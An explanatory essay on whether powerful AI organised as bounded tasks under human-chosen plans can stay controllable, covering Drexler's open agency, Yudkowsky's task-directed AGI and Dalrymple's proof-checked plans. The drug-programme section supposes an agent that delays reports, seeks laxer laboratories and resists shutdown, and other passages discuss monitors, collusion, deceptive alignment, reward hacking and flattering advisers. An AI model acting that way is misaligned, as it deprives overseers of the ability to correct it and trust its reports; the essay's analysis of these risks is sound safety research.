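# Can AI built from bounded, externally planned tasks stay under human control?

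## Bounded tasks, external plans and what control would mean

Researchers who study the dangers of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly considered a single program, more capable than any person, that has a goal, makes its own plans and carries them out. If the goal is wrong, people may no longer be able to correct it. A smaller group of researchers regards this kind of system as one option among several. They propose that AI could do even very large jobs as many separate tasks, each with a deadline and a budget, under plans that people read, compare and choose. People could then use AI to design a factory or develop a drug without building a machine that has long-run goals of its own.

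Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, named the best-known version open agency. In it, AI systems are organised into separate roles and people choose the plans. He contrasts this with the unified agent (his term is "unitary agent"), a single system that sets subgoals, plans and acts by itself. Its goals and plans sit inside the system, where people may be unable to read them. Drexler does not object to unified agents for narrow work with fast decisions, such as board games or driving. But for long jobs that call for many skills, he thinks that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks without making anything simpler.

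### Tasks that end

A bounded task has a defined result, a deadline and a budget, and it can be finished. An open-ended goal, such as "make as many paperclips as possible", can always be achieved more fully with more time, effort or resources. Some goals are harder to classify because they look bounded but are actually open-ended.

In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, retells the story with a more careful order. An outcome has a utility, or score, of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise. This order looks safe because it concerns only one cauldron and a few hours, and adding more water can't raise the score once the cauldron is 90% full.

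The workshop still floods if the broom is an expected-utility maximiser, a system that picks the course of action with the highest average score, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. When the only scores are 1 and 0, that average is the probability that the cauldron is full, which never quite reaches 1 because the broom's camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the broom's estimate is 0.99 when the water reaches the line. One more bucket might raise it to 0.995, and a check of the camera to 0.997. Each step takes more work and gains less, but the scoring doesn't penalise work, so some more laborious policy always scores higher, up to the limit of what the broom can do. Capping the score for a full cauldron therefore doesn't limit how much work the broom does to become more certain that it is full.

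The remedy is to change the rule the broom uses to choose a policy. A maximiser looks for the policy π with the largest expected utility, E[U | π]. A satisficer accepts any π for which E[U | π] is at least 0.95, carries it out and does no more. A broom that follows the second rule can finish, because extra effort would not satisfy the rule any better.

Arbital acknowledges that this rule secures little. Flooding the workshop would also pass the 95% test, so the rule permits a flood even though it no longer drives the broom towards one. The rule also doesn't cover what happens after 1pm. And some process inside the broom might still be open-ended, such as one that improves memory efficiency as far as possible. So a task needs both a stopping point and a specification of what counts as doing it, including what must not happen on the way, which here would mean keeping the floor dry.

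### Three places to put a limit

"Give it a budget" can describe quite different arrangements, and people who argue about bounded tasks often run them together.

The 95% rule is a limit written into the goal. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* gives another, an objective that penalizes the system for the resources it uses and for any effects outside the task. With a limit like this, the system gains nothing from another hour or another thousand dollars. The weakness is that the designers have to know the system really has the goal they wrote down.

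Other limits come from outside the system. A timer cuts the power, a bank declines a charge, or an account has no permission to delete files. These limits hold whatever the system is aiming at, as long as the mechanism works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models behave, calls for limits partly of this kind. Before a long job, the assistant and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and the points at which the assistant must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope as a form, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and it also applies to any other AI systems the assistant gives work to. Much of this is still instruction,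 and a model that doesn't follow rules could ignore an instruction to keep to its budget. A card with $4,000 on it would limit even that model's spending, unless it could get a second card. An older OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, gives plainer examples of outside limits. The company running an agent can block it from acting without explicit approval, and a user can decline to give it purchasing authority.

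Engineers can also limit what the system is able to do. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed compressing an AI system into the smallest program that could still learn, then teaching copies of it only what one specialty requires. A superhuman system for designing hypersonic aircraft might have extensive knowledge of aerodynamics and none of politics. If engineers also restart the system from the same saved state for each task, it carries nothing over between tasks. Drexler warned that someone could combine such specialists into a larger system with no effective limits on its capabilities. His later work relies much less on restricting a system's knowledge. He writes that large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles in an open agency.

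These limits affect the broom very differently. A timer set for 1pm stops the maximising broom at 1pm, provided that the broom cannot tamper with the timer, but the water keeps rising until then. A smaller bucket slows the flood without stopping it, and only the 95% rule gives the broom a point at which its task is finished.

### Plans written outside the system

External planning means that someone or something other than the executing system writes the plan and puts it where people and other systems can compare it with alternatives, revise it or reject it. The planner is the system or group of systems that produces plans for others to carry out. Large jobs also need an orchestrator, which assigns tasks to other components and combines their results.

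Drexler briefly gives the example of travel planning, in which AI systems propose alternatives and advise on choices, and the bounded task is making reservations. Suppose a traveller asks for ways of getting to a conference in Lisbon. One system produces six itineraries, and another points out that the cheapest allows only forty minutes to change planes. After the traveller picks the third itinerary and moves the return flight to Sunday, a system with access to a payment card books the chosen flights and hotel. Booking is the only action the traveller has delegated. The booking system works from a finished plan and never has the goal of getting anyone to Lisbon, and its task ends once the reservations are made.

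OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes a nearly identical trip, except that the assistant chooses the plan. A user asks the assistant to plan and book four days in London. The assistant asks the user to confirm the terms, which are flights from San Francisco, preferably non-stop, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total of $4,000, and everything reserved within 24 hours. If the user agrees, the assistant looks for an itinerary that fits and books it. The task is bounded because the user approves these limits, but much of the planning remains internal. Boundedness and external planning are separable, so an argument for one does not automatically apply to the other.

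Part of Drexler's case for external plans is that a plan carried out by another component must be in a form that component can interpret, so it cannot remain a pattern of activity inside one network. He thinks people will often be able to read the plan too, "with caveats", and that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

### Where the idea came from

The modern discussion starts with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute was a research group that expected advanced AI to take the form of an agent. Karnofsky offered Google Maps as the alternative. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. He illustrated the difference with two short programs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available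 data. The agent then executes that action, while the "tool" summarises the calculation for a person. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, set out a broader classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of possibly very long-range aims. A genie might also describe what it was about to do before doing it. Bostrom thought the distinction between genies and sovereigns was slight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, developed the genie into "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad competence), which pursues a series of limited goals set by its user and must meet a list of further safety requirements. The name misled one commenter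 on the Arbital entry, who had assumed it meant a system without autonomy and found it meant "an optionally autonomous satisficing agent".

Drexler started from how companies build software. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". The book-length report of the same name (Drexler, 2019) extended this to AI at and beyond human level. Its model case is machine translation, where the system receives text, returns a translation and is then finished, however much it knows about history or chemistry. General intelligence would belong to the whole collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, and agents would be one product among many. Open agency followed once large language models, which are trained to predict text, had shown that one system could generate many different plans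 on request. The same models weakened part of the earlier case. Looking back after four years, Drexler granted that they may have made general agents easier to build than he had expected and that people will probably build them, which makes his proposal more of a recommendation than a forecast.

### Control, and what could defeat it

An arrangement of AI systems is controllable if the people in charge of it can see what is planned, stop it, change it, and not be overruled. Mickey met the first condition because he could see what the broom was doing, but when he tried to destroy it, it repaired itself and made more brooms. The definition does not cover whether people will use their control well. Bostrom's oracle, for example, could work exactly as intended and still serve a bad purpose.

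An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, changed instructions and shutdown without resistance. Control is a broader idea because it describes the whole arrangement, including the people. An outside limit might keep a system under control even if it isn't corrigible, for as long as the limit holds.

People usually expect AI systems to resist control because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference. The maximising broom would have reason to protect itself even without fearing death, because a broken broom cannot make a full cauldron more probable. Drexler accepts the thesis for goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future, but denies that it applies to systems built for tasks with a bounded time horizon, however intelligent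 they are. OpenAI addresses the same danger by prohibiting its models from pursuing self-preservation, the evasion of shutdown or the accumulation of computing power as ends in themselves.

Control can also fail because people won't accept the capability tax, which is the loss in performance or the extra cost of using a limited design instead of the best unlimited one. The size of this tax depends heavily on how often a person has to step in. *Superintelligence 15* compares an AI that checks in once a day with one that must wait for approval each time it allocates its internal resources. Overseeing the first might take little effort, but the second could become very slow. Even if the tax is small compared with the catastrophe it prevents, it may be too high for supervised systems to compete with unsupervised ones.

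All of this is easy to accept for hotel bookings, but the dispute is about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, for instance because it automates research itself. The question is whether AI that powerful can do its work as bounded tasks, under plans that people choose, and stay under their control. The answer depends on five points. On motive, the sides disagree about whether a limit on time and money removes a system's reason to seek power. On specification, they disagree about whether people can state and enforce a task and its limits as they mean them. On plan review, the problem is how people can judge proposals from a planner more capable than they are. On cost, the question is how large the capability tax would be and who would bear it. On scale, the question is whether control over each part still amounts to control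 when millions of parts do most of the work.

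## The case for organising powerful AI around bounded tasks

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler bases his open agency model on the way people already carry out large projects. He observes that spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything about them and no single agent controls the whole project. Planners draw up alternatives, managers choose among them, and departments carry out assignments within a budget. An open agency keeps this division of work and gives most of the jobs to AI.

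### How an open agency works

A job begins when people send a request to several generative models, which produce text, designs or plans from a prompt. The prompt may contain a goal, a spending limit, a rough sketch and examples of earlier plans. The models produce competing proposals, most of which are discarded. A planning model receives its goal as part of a prompt, and the next prompt can contain a different one. Drexler thinks this makes it different from a unified agent, which may defend its goal against change.

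Other models then critique the proposals, looking for hidden drawbacks, missing steps and harmful side effects. Drexler wants these critics to differ from the planners, and from one another, in their knowledge and objectives. One reliable critic could then expose a misleading plan that the others had approved, as long as the systems don't collude. He thinks designers can prevent collusion.

Drexler would have people make the choices while AI advisers compete to explain the options and their problems. An adviser more capable than its client could do harm simply by being persuasive. Drexler's answer is to optimise the adviser only for V, the expected value of the result if the client accepts its plan. An adviser optimised for results would instead score roughly P × V, where P is the probability that the client accepts, so it could gain by being more persuasive as well as by offering better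 plans. With V alone as its score, it gains nothing by raising P. Drexler would also have advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, because people often can't reduce what they want to a single number.

The approved plan is divided into increments and assigned to specialised systems, which compete to deliver reliable results on budget and on schedule. Each system receives authority and resources for its own increment. Monitoring systems check spending, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to people. Even when nobody can read a system's inner workings, the services it calls on can reveal something about what it is doing. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production will ordinarily call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it calls on a service for synthesising neurotoxins, the monitor should raise an alarm.

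These reports lead to a revised plan. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that corrigibility is inherent in the design because any sensible plan includes arrangements for revising it. This argument covers changes to the plan, but it doesn't show that a component halfway through an assignment would accept a shutdown. Drexler needs a separate argument about motive for that.

Drexler stresses that dividing work among the roles of proposer, critic, executor and monitor does not mean giving each system only part of the competence. A single model could fill every role, for instance as separate copies with different instructions and information. So open agency is not a proposal to keep AI weak, and if the planners improve, the critics can improve with them. This is in some tension with Drexler's point that similarity among systems makes collusion easier, since copies of one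 model are about as similar as systems can be.

### From bounded tasks to no power-seeking

A system in any of these roles might still pursue more than its assignment. Drexler argues that it need not, drawing on two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no restriction on what its final goal could be. People often cite it to warn that a superintelligent system might care only about paperclips. Drexler points out that such a system could just as well have a goal that ends with the current task, such as translating one sentence.

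The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Bostrom names five of them: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Drexler notes that Bostrom linked these to a wide range of final goals, not to all of them, and had in mind goals that concern the future. All five means bring their benefits later, so a translation system with no goal beyond translating the current sentence would gain nothing from them, even if it were made more intelligent.

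What Drexler disputes is that high capability has to bring an open-ended goal with it. His argument has four premises:

1. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that persistently pursue open-ended goals.
2. A system of any level of capability can have a bounded goal instead.
3. Practical tasks, including those that make up AI research, are bounded in scope and duration, or people can readily make them so.
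4. Activity outside the task uses resources, so a process that rewards efficient work selects against it.

If all four hold, AI can be highly capable, and do the work people want from it, without seeking power.

Drexler argues that even AI research can be divided into bounded tasks, although "make AI better" sounds like an open-ended goal. Translating a text and developing a translation system are separate tasks, and each has to be finished without undue cost or delay. The same is true of asking users what they want, configuring a system, supplying it with computing power, checking its quality and upgrading it. Designing a better translation system for given hardware within three weeks is a bounded task, and so is designing a system that will design such systems. Progress in AI as a whole may have no end point, but no component needs to have that progress as its goal. Drexler finds it hard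 to name human goals that an unbounded system would serve better, apart from goals that are explicitly about optimising the world.

He describes such tasks as "readily or naturally bounded", so the premise is partly a claim about what designers could do. It would still hold if some company turned out to have built a research system with an open-ended goal, as long as the company could have got the same research from bounded tasks.

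The premise about resources matters more than it might seem. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead a system to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A narrow subject is therefore not enough to keep a task bounded, and neither is a deadline, since Mickey's maximising broom had a deadline and kept pouring water.

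A penalty for work changes the broom's behaviour. Suppose that its score is now the probability that the cauldron is full, minus 0.01 for every bucket. The bucket that raised its estimate from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 0.005 to the score but incurs a penalty of 0.01, so the broom does better to stop. With a penalty of 0.001, it would fetch that bucket and stop somewhat later. Stronger optimisation therefore tends to make a system with a bounded task safer when its objective includes the penalties that Drexler proposes. Engineers could set the penalty for computing far above its market price, so that planning unrelated to the task lowers the system's score too much to be worth keeping.

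In this argument, the selection happens mostly during development. Designing a bus to be a good bus makes it less likely to set a land speed record, even though the designers don't forbid it. Drexler expects a similar effect at every stage of AI development. Researchers keep the tools that help to build good systems, and developers keep the components that perform well in use. At each step, a version that uses a fifth of its computing to plan for its own future should be dropped in favour of one that doesn't. No component has the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world.

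However, selection for efficiency only removes tendencies that use substantial resources. A stray tendency that uses almost none could survive, and selection would favour one that improves the measured result. Drexler partly allows for this, writing that a trained system might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". That does not rule out all power-seeking, because gaining some extra access or influence might take few resources or help with the task.

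Drexler accepts that Bostrom's five subgoals will appear somewhere. Companies scrap software that breaks down, pay for security that protects its integrity, and fund research that improves it. AI services taken together will therefore tend to persist, improve and attract resources, as businesses in an economy do. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, by analogy with a plant growing towards light, and thinks it is a mistake to infer from them that the services as a whole have a will.

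### What training selects for

So far the argument concerns goals that people assign. Animals have drives that nobody assigned, and a capable AI system might acquire some too. Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that the way developers make AI gives no general reason to expect this.

Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so every capacity of animal minds developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI training does not reward a system's own survival. Developers keep the numerical settings that reduce a network's errors on training tasks, the network designs that learn efficiently, and the data and procedures that reliably produce useful systems. Unlike an organism that dies early, a poor intermediate version of a network still contributes, because the training algorithm uses its errors to adjust the settings.

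Drexler compares the result to domestic animals. Breeders selected dogs for work and companionship, and cattle for docility and milk, and many of those traits would be handicaps in the wild. Developers likewise keep models that people find useful and pleasant. By default, this produces what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one. Other optimists have made the same point more briefly. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, sets out a version in which digital systems need not develop a human-like drive for dominance because natural selection did not produce them. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, describes this refusal to picture AI as a kind of person as central to Drexler's thinking.

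The essay's title is stronger than its argument, and Drexler has acknowledged that it drops important qualifiers. In *The Resource Frame*, a substantial revision of the essay, Drexler (2026) adds a list of claims he is not making and accepts that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour. Language models learn from the writing of people who wanted to stay alive and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Self-preserving behaviour could also come from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), from designs that keep a goal in place over time, or from companies that use AI to maximise profit.

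Drexler calls all this contingent agency. It depends on choices about training and design, so different choices can reduce it, whereas a drive inherent in intelligence would be much harder to counter.

The revision also makes an argument about the burden of proof. Someone who thinks capable AI must become dangerous has to show that this is true of every sufficiently capable system, while Drexler needs only one workable design that keeps such systems bounded and steerable. The logic is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence and ambition are inseparable. But a safe design protects people only if developers use it. If customers will pay for systems that pursue a goal for months, agency could become about as common as if capable AI required it.

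### A drug programme, organised both ways

Drexler applies the design to medical research in reply to an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, multiplying robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects. Drexler argues that developers would have no reason to treat medical research as a single task. Some people develop techniques or run experiments, others allocate money, review rival proposals or treat patients, and regulators and citizens' groups monitor the work. Human oversight is already part of medical research, and the law often requires it.

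Drexler gives no budgets, so the figures in this example are invented. A foundation wants a pill that slows pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its board will spend up to $35 million over four years to get a drug through a first trial in people. It sends this request to six planning systems, each with two days and $5,000 of computing, then gives five critics a day and $2,000 each to review the plans. One critic finds that the cheapest plan relies on a mouse test that has been a poor predictor of human results. Another finds that two of the plans would block a protein that the heart also needs. The board picks a slower plan, requires a backup compound, and funds only the first task.

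| Task | Budget | Time | Handover | Reason to stop early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the proteins that drive the scarring | $0.4m | 10 weeks | Five candidates, with the evidence for each | No candidate has support from human tissue |
| Find compounds that block the chosen protein | $3m | 8 months | Up to 20 compounds and their test results | No compound works at a tolerable dose |
| Improve the best compound and test it in animals | $14m | 18 months | One compound with its safety data | Organ damage below ten times the planned dose |
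| Make pills for the trial | $5m | 6 months | 4,000 pills and purity reports | Impurities above the legal limit |
| Test the pills in 60 volunteers | $9m | 12 months | Results for the board and the regulator | A serious reaction, or a doctor's order |

The system that looks for compounds can spend up to $3 million on tests from one laboratory. It can't recruit volunteers or decide what happens next. Its assignment ends when it hands over the list, whether or not the foundation ever helps a patient. Someone at the foundation must sign for each handover before the money for the next task is released. In Drexler's view, none of this requires a formal definition of health, just as translation systems work without a formal definition of translation.

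After nine months of animal testing, rats on eight times the planned dose show liver damage. This meets the stop condition, so the system ends its work on the compound and returns its data and the unspent $6 million. A monitoring system reports this to the board, which asks the planners for options. Repairing the compound would cost $6 million and take 15 months, which would break the four-year limit. The board could instead switch to the backup, which would cost $7 million and take ten months, or abandon the programme. It chooses the backup. If everything else goes to plan, the programme will cost about $32.4 million and take a little over 47 months.

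Suppose that the foundation instead gives a unified agent the same scientific ability and tells it to cure pulmonary fibrosis. The agent might pick the same protein and find the same compound, and an observer might notice little difference for the first year and a half. The two programmes diverge when the liver damage is found. That result ends an assignment in the open agency, but for the agent it is an obstacle to a goal that remains in force. If the agent expects the board to cancel the compound, it has a reason to look for a laboratory with laxer standards or to delay its report. More money, more laboratories and continued operation would all keep improving the chance of a cure, so a shutdown order would threaten the agent's goal. Even an approved drug wouldn't fully achieve that goal, because some patients would not respond to it.

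The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because it changes several things at once. In a discussion of *the open agency model*, one commenter accused Drexler of attacking a straw man, since people could give a unified agent time and budget limits too. The foundation could tell its agent to stop after four years and $35 million, but the agent would still choose the protein, interpret the liver result and decide what to tell the board. In the open agency, the board hears about the liver from a separate monitoring system assigned to report problems. Dividing the roles provides that protection, which would be worth having even if deadlines had no effect on motive.

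### What Drexler concedes

Open agencies would not prevent people from building dangerous agents. Drexler accepts that there is no clear line between safe AI services and unsafe agents, and that services able to develop any kind of AI could also develop the kind that Bostrom feared. Because many people want to build such an agent, he thinks somebody probably will unless others prevent it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) says that somebody will do it eventually, even if only for amusement.

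Drexler hopes that by the time a rogue agent appears, people will already have highly capable services for detecting it and planning a response. Together, these defences would have to make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve, which he says may require human coordination that is hard to get. Safety would then depend on defenders being ahead of rogue agents, and limiting the defenders' own tasks cannot guarantee that.

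Bad actors would also gain power, because an open agency serves whoever makes the choices. Drexler writes that the people who deploy AI might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious, and that even a guarantee of well-behaved AI would not solve this problem. He describes an "unpleasantly realistic" case in which a learning system has internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Here people would have chosen the open-ended goal themselves, which they could easily do.

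Drexler now ranks a less dramatic danger first. If developers select AI for pleasing people, they may get systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want, at the expense of their judgement and independence. He cites social media, where optimising for attention has produced addiction and polarisation without any system pursuing goals of its own. The same pressure could weaken the human choice of a plan, the step on which open agency most depends. Drexler expects that where AI advisers compete for customers, the market may reward appealing advice over sound advice. An adviser optimised only for V, the value of a plan if the client accepts it, could lose business to one that flatters its clients.

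Drexler also lists technical risks that remain, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers intended, and deceptive alignment, in which it only appears to share their aims. He considers these to be engineering and governance problems, not inevitable results of capability. Deceptive alignment is awkward for the argument from bounded tasks, because that argument assumes that a system given a bounded goal actually has that goal. *The Resource Frame* therefore claims only that the structure offers "risk reduction, not elimination".

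Drexler's concession most relevant to the design is that AI services that are each harmless might, once connected, start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He does not know what conditions would prevent this. He calls for engineers to work out how to make connected services stable, reliable and transparent, and for researchers who study agents to describe the unwanted behaviour so that engineers can recognise it. In the drug programme, a board signs for five handovers, but if millions of services bought work from one another, no person would look at most of the handovers.

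## Stricter versions: bounded motives, proved limits and planners without goals

Open agency relies mainly on dividing the work among separate AI systems. If one of them pursues something open-ended, the rest of the organisation has to catch it. Some researchers also want powerful AI that does a chosen job and then stops, but think that dividing the work is not enough protection on its own. Yudkowsky would limit everything a system tries to do, including its internal housekeeping. David Dalrymple, who publishes as "davidad", would accept a plan from an untrusted AI only if it came with a mathematical proof. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals.

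### Limits at every internal level

Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI can be a single system that plans and acts by itself, so its safety depends on what happens inside it. According to Arbital, giving it a task that can be finished is only a start, because even the satisficing broom could contain a process that saves memory without limit.

Suppose the system searching for compounds in the fibrosis programme has to hand over twenty and then stop. It compares millions of molecules, and one of its subprocesses has the goal of storing them in as little space as possible. This goal is as open-ended as making paperclips, because a slightly better compression method may always exist and more computing power would help to find it. If the subprocess is a simple piece of code, the worst result is wasted electricity. If it can plan, it has a reason to acquire more computers and to keep running even after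 the system hands over the twenty compounds, because that doesn't achieve the subprocess's own goal.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore asks for an AI that tries to do only "a bounded amount at every level of internal organization". The compression process might stop once it has halved memory use, or give up after ten minutes. A programmer could easily write such limits into conventional software, but nobody writes a neural network's internal processes, which form during training. Engineers would have to find every process that optimises something and check that each one stops. Yudkowsky describes one kind of task AI that would make this easier, built from algorithms that people mostly understand and that change little, but today's most capable systems are very different.

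Bounded tasks also let the AI ask what an order means, because the user is available before and during the work. The compound-finder could ask whether the compound should block the protein throughout the body or only in the lungs. This helps only if the AI recognises that the order is ambiguous.

A limited task also needs only limited abilities. An AI in charge of the long-run future would presumably improve itself as much as it could, whereas an AI that looks for compounds doesn't need to persuade anyone, and engineers could try to leave out detailed models of human minds. *Limited AGI* expresses the principle as "don't run the search", rather than running a dangerous search and making sure that it returns the right answer. Arbital warns that this is harder than it looks. A general AI doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so engineers can't set the two abilities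 to different levels. Because of instrumental convergence, a tendency to increase its own abilities could also arise throughout the system, and designers would have to prevent it everywhere.

Yudkowsky lists many unsolved problems, using the test case of an AI ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. The AI first has to learn what the user means. If someone teaches it about strawberries by pressing a button whenever one appears, it might learn to pursue button presses and look for ways to get them without strawberries. If every training photo of a camouflaged tank shows a sunny day, it should notice that "tanks" and "sunny days" both fit the examples, and ask which is meant. It should stay close to familiar methods, such as cooking a burrito rather than making one with nanotechnology. An abort button has to stop both the AI and whatever it has set in motion, or tiny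 machines could go on painting after the AI had shut down.

The list also includes penalties for side effects, plans that people can inspect, and "mild optimisation", which means trying only moderately hard. Mild optimisation is still an open problem because a satisficer, an AI that settles for a good enough result, might approve of building a maximiser. Even if all these problems were solved, the user would control a powerful AI and would still be tempted to misuse it. Yudkowsky suspects that an AI with long-run goals of its own may be impossible to get right in practice, and regards task-directed AGI as extremely hard but perhaps not impossible.

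### A plan with a proof attached

Dalrymple would rather check the AI's output than depend on knowing what is going on inside it, as Yudkowsky's approach requires. His 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, combined Drexler's separate roles with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a system meets stated requirements. He now considers it largely outdated, but his later work keeps its central idea. A factory for protective masks, an example he used in a later interview, can show how the stages fit together.

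The work starts with a formal model of the relevant part of the world. For the factory, this would cover the machines, the materials and their physics. AI systems draft the model from scientific data, and people review it much as programmers review code, until they understand it as well as they understand existing science. Other AI systems look for events that the model allows but would be very surprising in reality, since these may reveal mistakes in the model. Where nobody knows the right probabilities, the model contains a set of probability distributions instead of one.

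People then write a specification in the language of the model, again with help from AI. It could require the factory to produce masks of a certain quality and nothing else. Some of the AI helpers look for outcomes that satisfy the current wording but people would hate. Dalrymple doesn't expect the specification to capture everything people value. He hopes to find a smaller set of conditions that would make human survival very likely if they all held.

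Next, an AI system searches for a policy (a rule that selects an action in each situation) that meets the specification over a fixed period. It trains against the model while a simulator keeps supplying cases that the current policy handles badly. A program called a model checker then tries to prove a limit on how badly the policy could perform. AI can speed up the checker but has no influence over whether a proof counts as correct.

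Before deployment, the people affected receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, and decide together whether to go ahead. The deployed policy makes high-level decisions and delegates quick, detailed work to systems with short, narrow tasks. Dalrymple suggests that this top-level policy could run for "some number of decades" and might build infrastructure on a planetary scale. That is a bounded task by definition, but people would have far fewer chances to reconsider than they would with the drug programme's five handovers.

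What would the proof establish? Let K be the set of probability distributions in the model, π the policy and T the end of its period. The proof would show that

P(the policy breaks the specification by T | π) ≤ ε, for every P in K,

where ε is the risk that people have agreed to accept, perhaps one in a million. A policy fails if even one distribution in K gives a higher risk. In a reply to davidad, Nate Soares summarised the hope behind this: whatever trick a hostile AI tries to slip past people, some model in the set should expose it. Soares also pointed out that an AI capable of finding such a policy would be putting the theorem under adversarial pressure.

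A valid proof would cover the entire neural network, including the parts nobody can interpret. It would also hold whatever the system's motives were, so deceptive alignment is less of a problem here than it was for Drexler's argument. A policy that would break the specification in the modelled world has no valid proof, whether the cause is deception, a training accident or an ordinary bug.

However, the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If a solvent in the mask factory reacts with a cleaning fluid to produce a poisonous gas, and the model doesn't include this reaction, the proof can be flawless and the workers can still die. They could also die if the model includes the gas but the specification doesn't mention the workers. Dalrymple accepts that a model is not the same as reality, but thinks that people can make good enough models, particularly if they use sets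 of probabilities to allow for what they don't know. He also wrote that if any of his main assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be a flop and not a catastrophe. This is plausible if the checker can't find a proof, but much less plausible if nobody thought to put a hazard in the model.

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe must be wrong about some agent. The proof constructs an agent that looks up the algorithm's verdict on itself and does the opposite. This doesn't defeat Dalrymple's design, because a model checker can reject every policy that lacks a proof. It would reject the contrary agent, which would then behave safely, so the error would be a needless rejection. The paper argues that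 a narrower test doesn't help, because choosing which agents to test is the same problem again. But the checker can avoid that choice because it only has to verify a proof, which a computer can do mechanically. The drawback is that it may reject many policies that are both safe and useful.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British public research agency, backed Dalrymple's idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning.

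Dalrymple cancelled that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. The money went into tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026 the programme had also changed its purpose. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

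The first application is cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. A good precedent is seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof, which withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a manned helicopter. Larger systems were hard to verify because the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with size, but AI could now remove much of that effort. Still, proving that software is secure is a much smaller achievement than proving that a decades-long policy is safe. Ammann expects the remaining trust to rest mostly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme ends in late 2027.

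ARIA announced that Dalrymple has since handed the programme to Ammann and become its technical adviser. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed governments would make every sufficiently powerful developer use AI by his method or an equivalent. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible, partly because China is trying to overcome its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He still thinks the method is technically feasible.

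The strictest version would keep a superintelligent AI in a secure container and give it only problems with one correct answer. For example, it might have to find the best mask design according to a ranked list of fifty criteria, including smoothness, so that it had no freedom to engrave a hidden message. The AI could still withhold the answer, but it couldn't gain influence by choosing between answers. Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5–12% of GDP.

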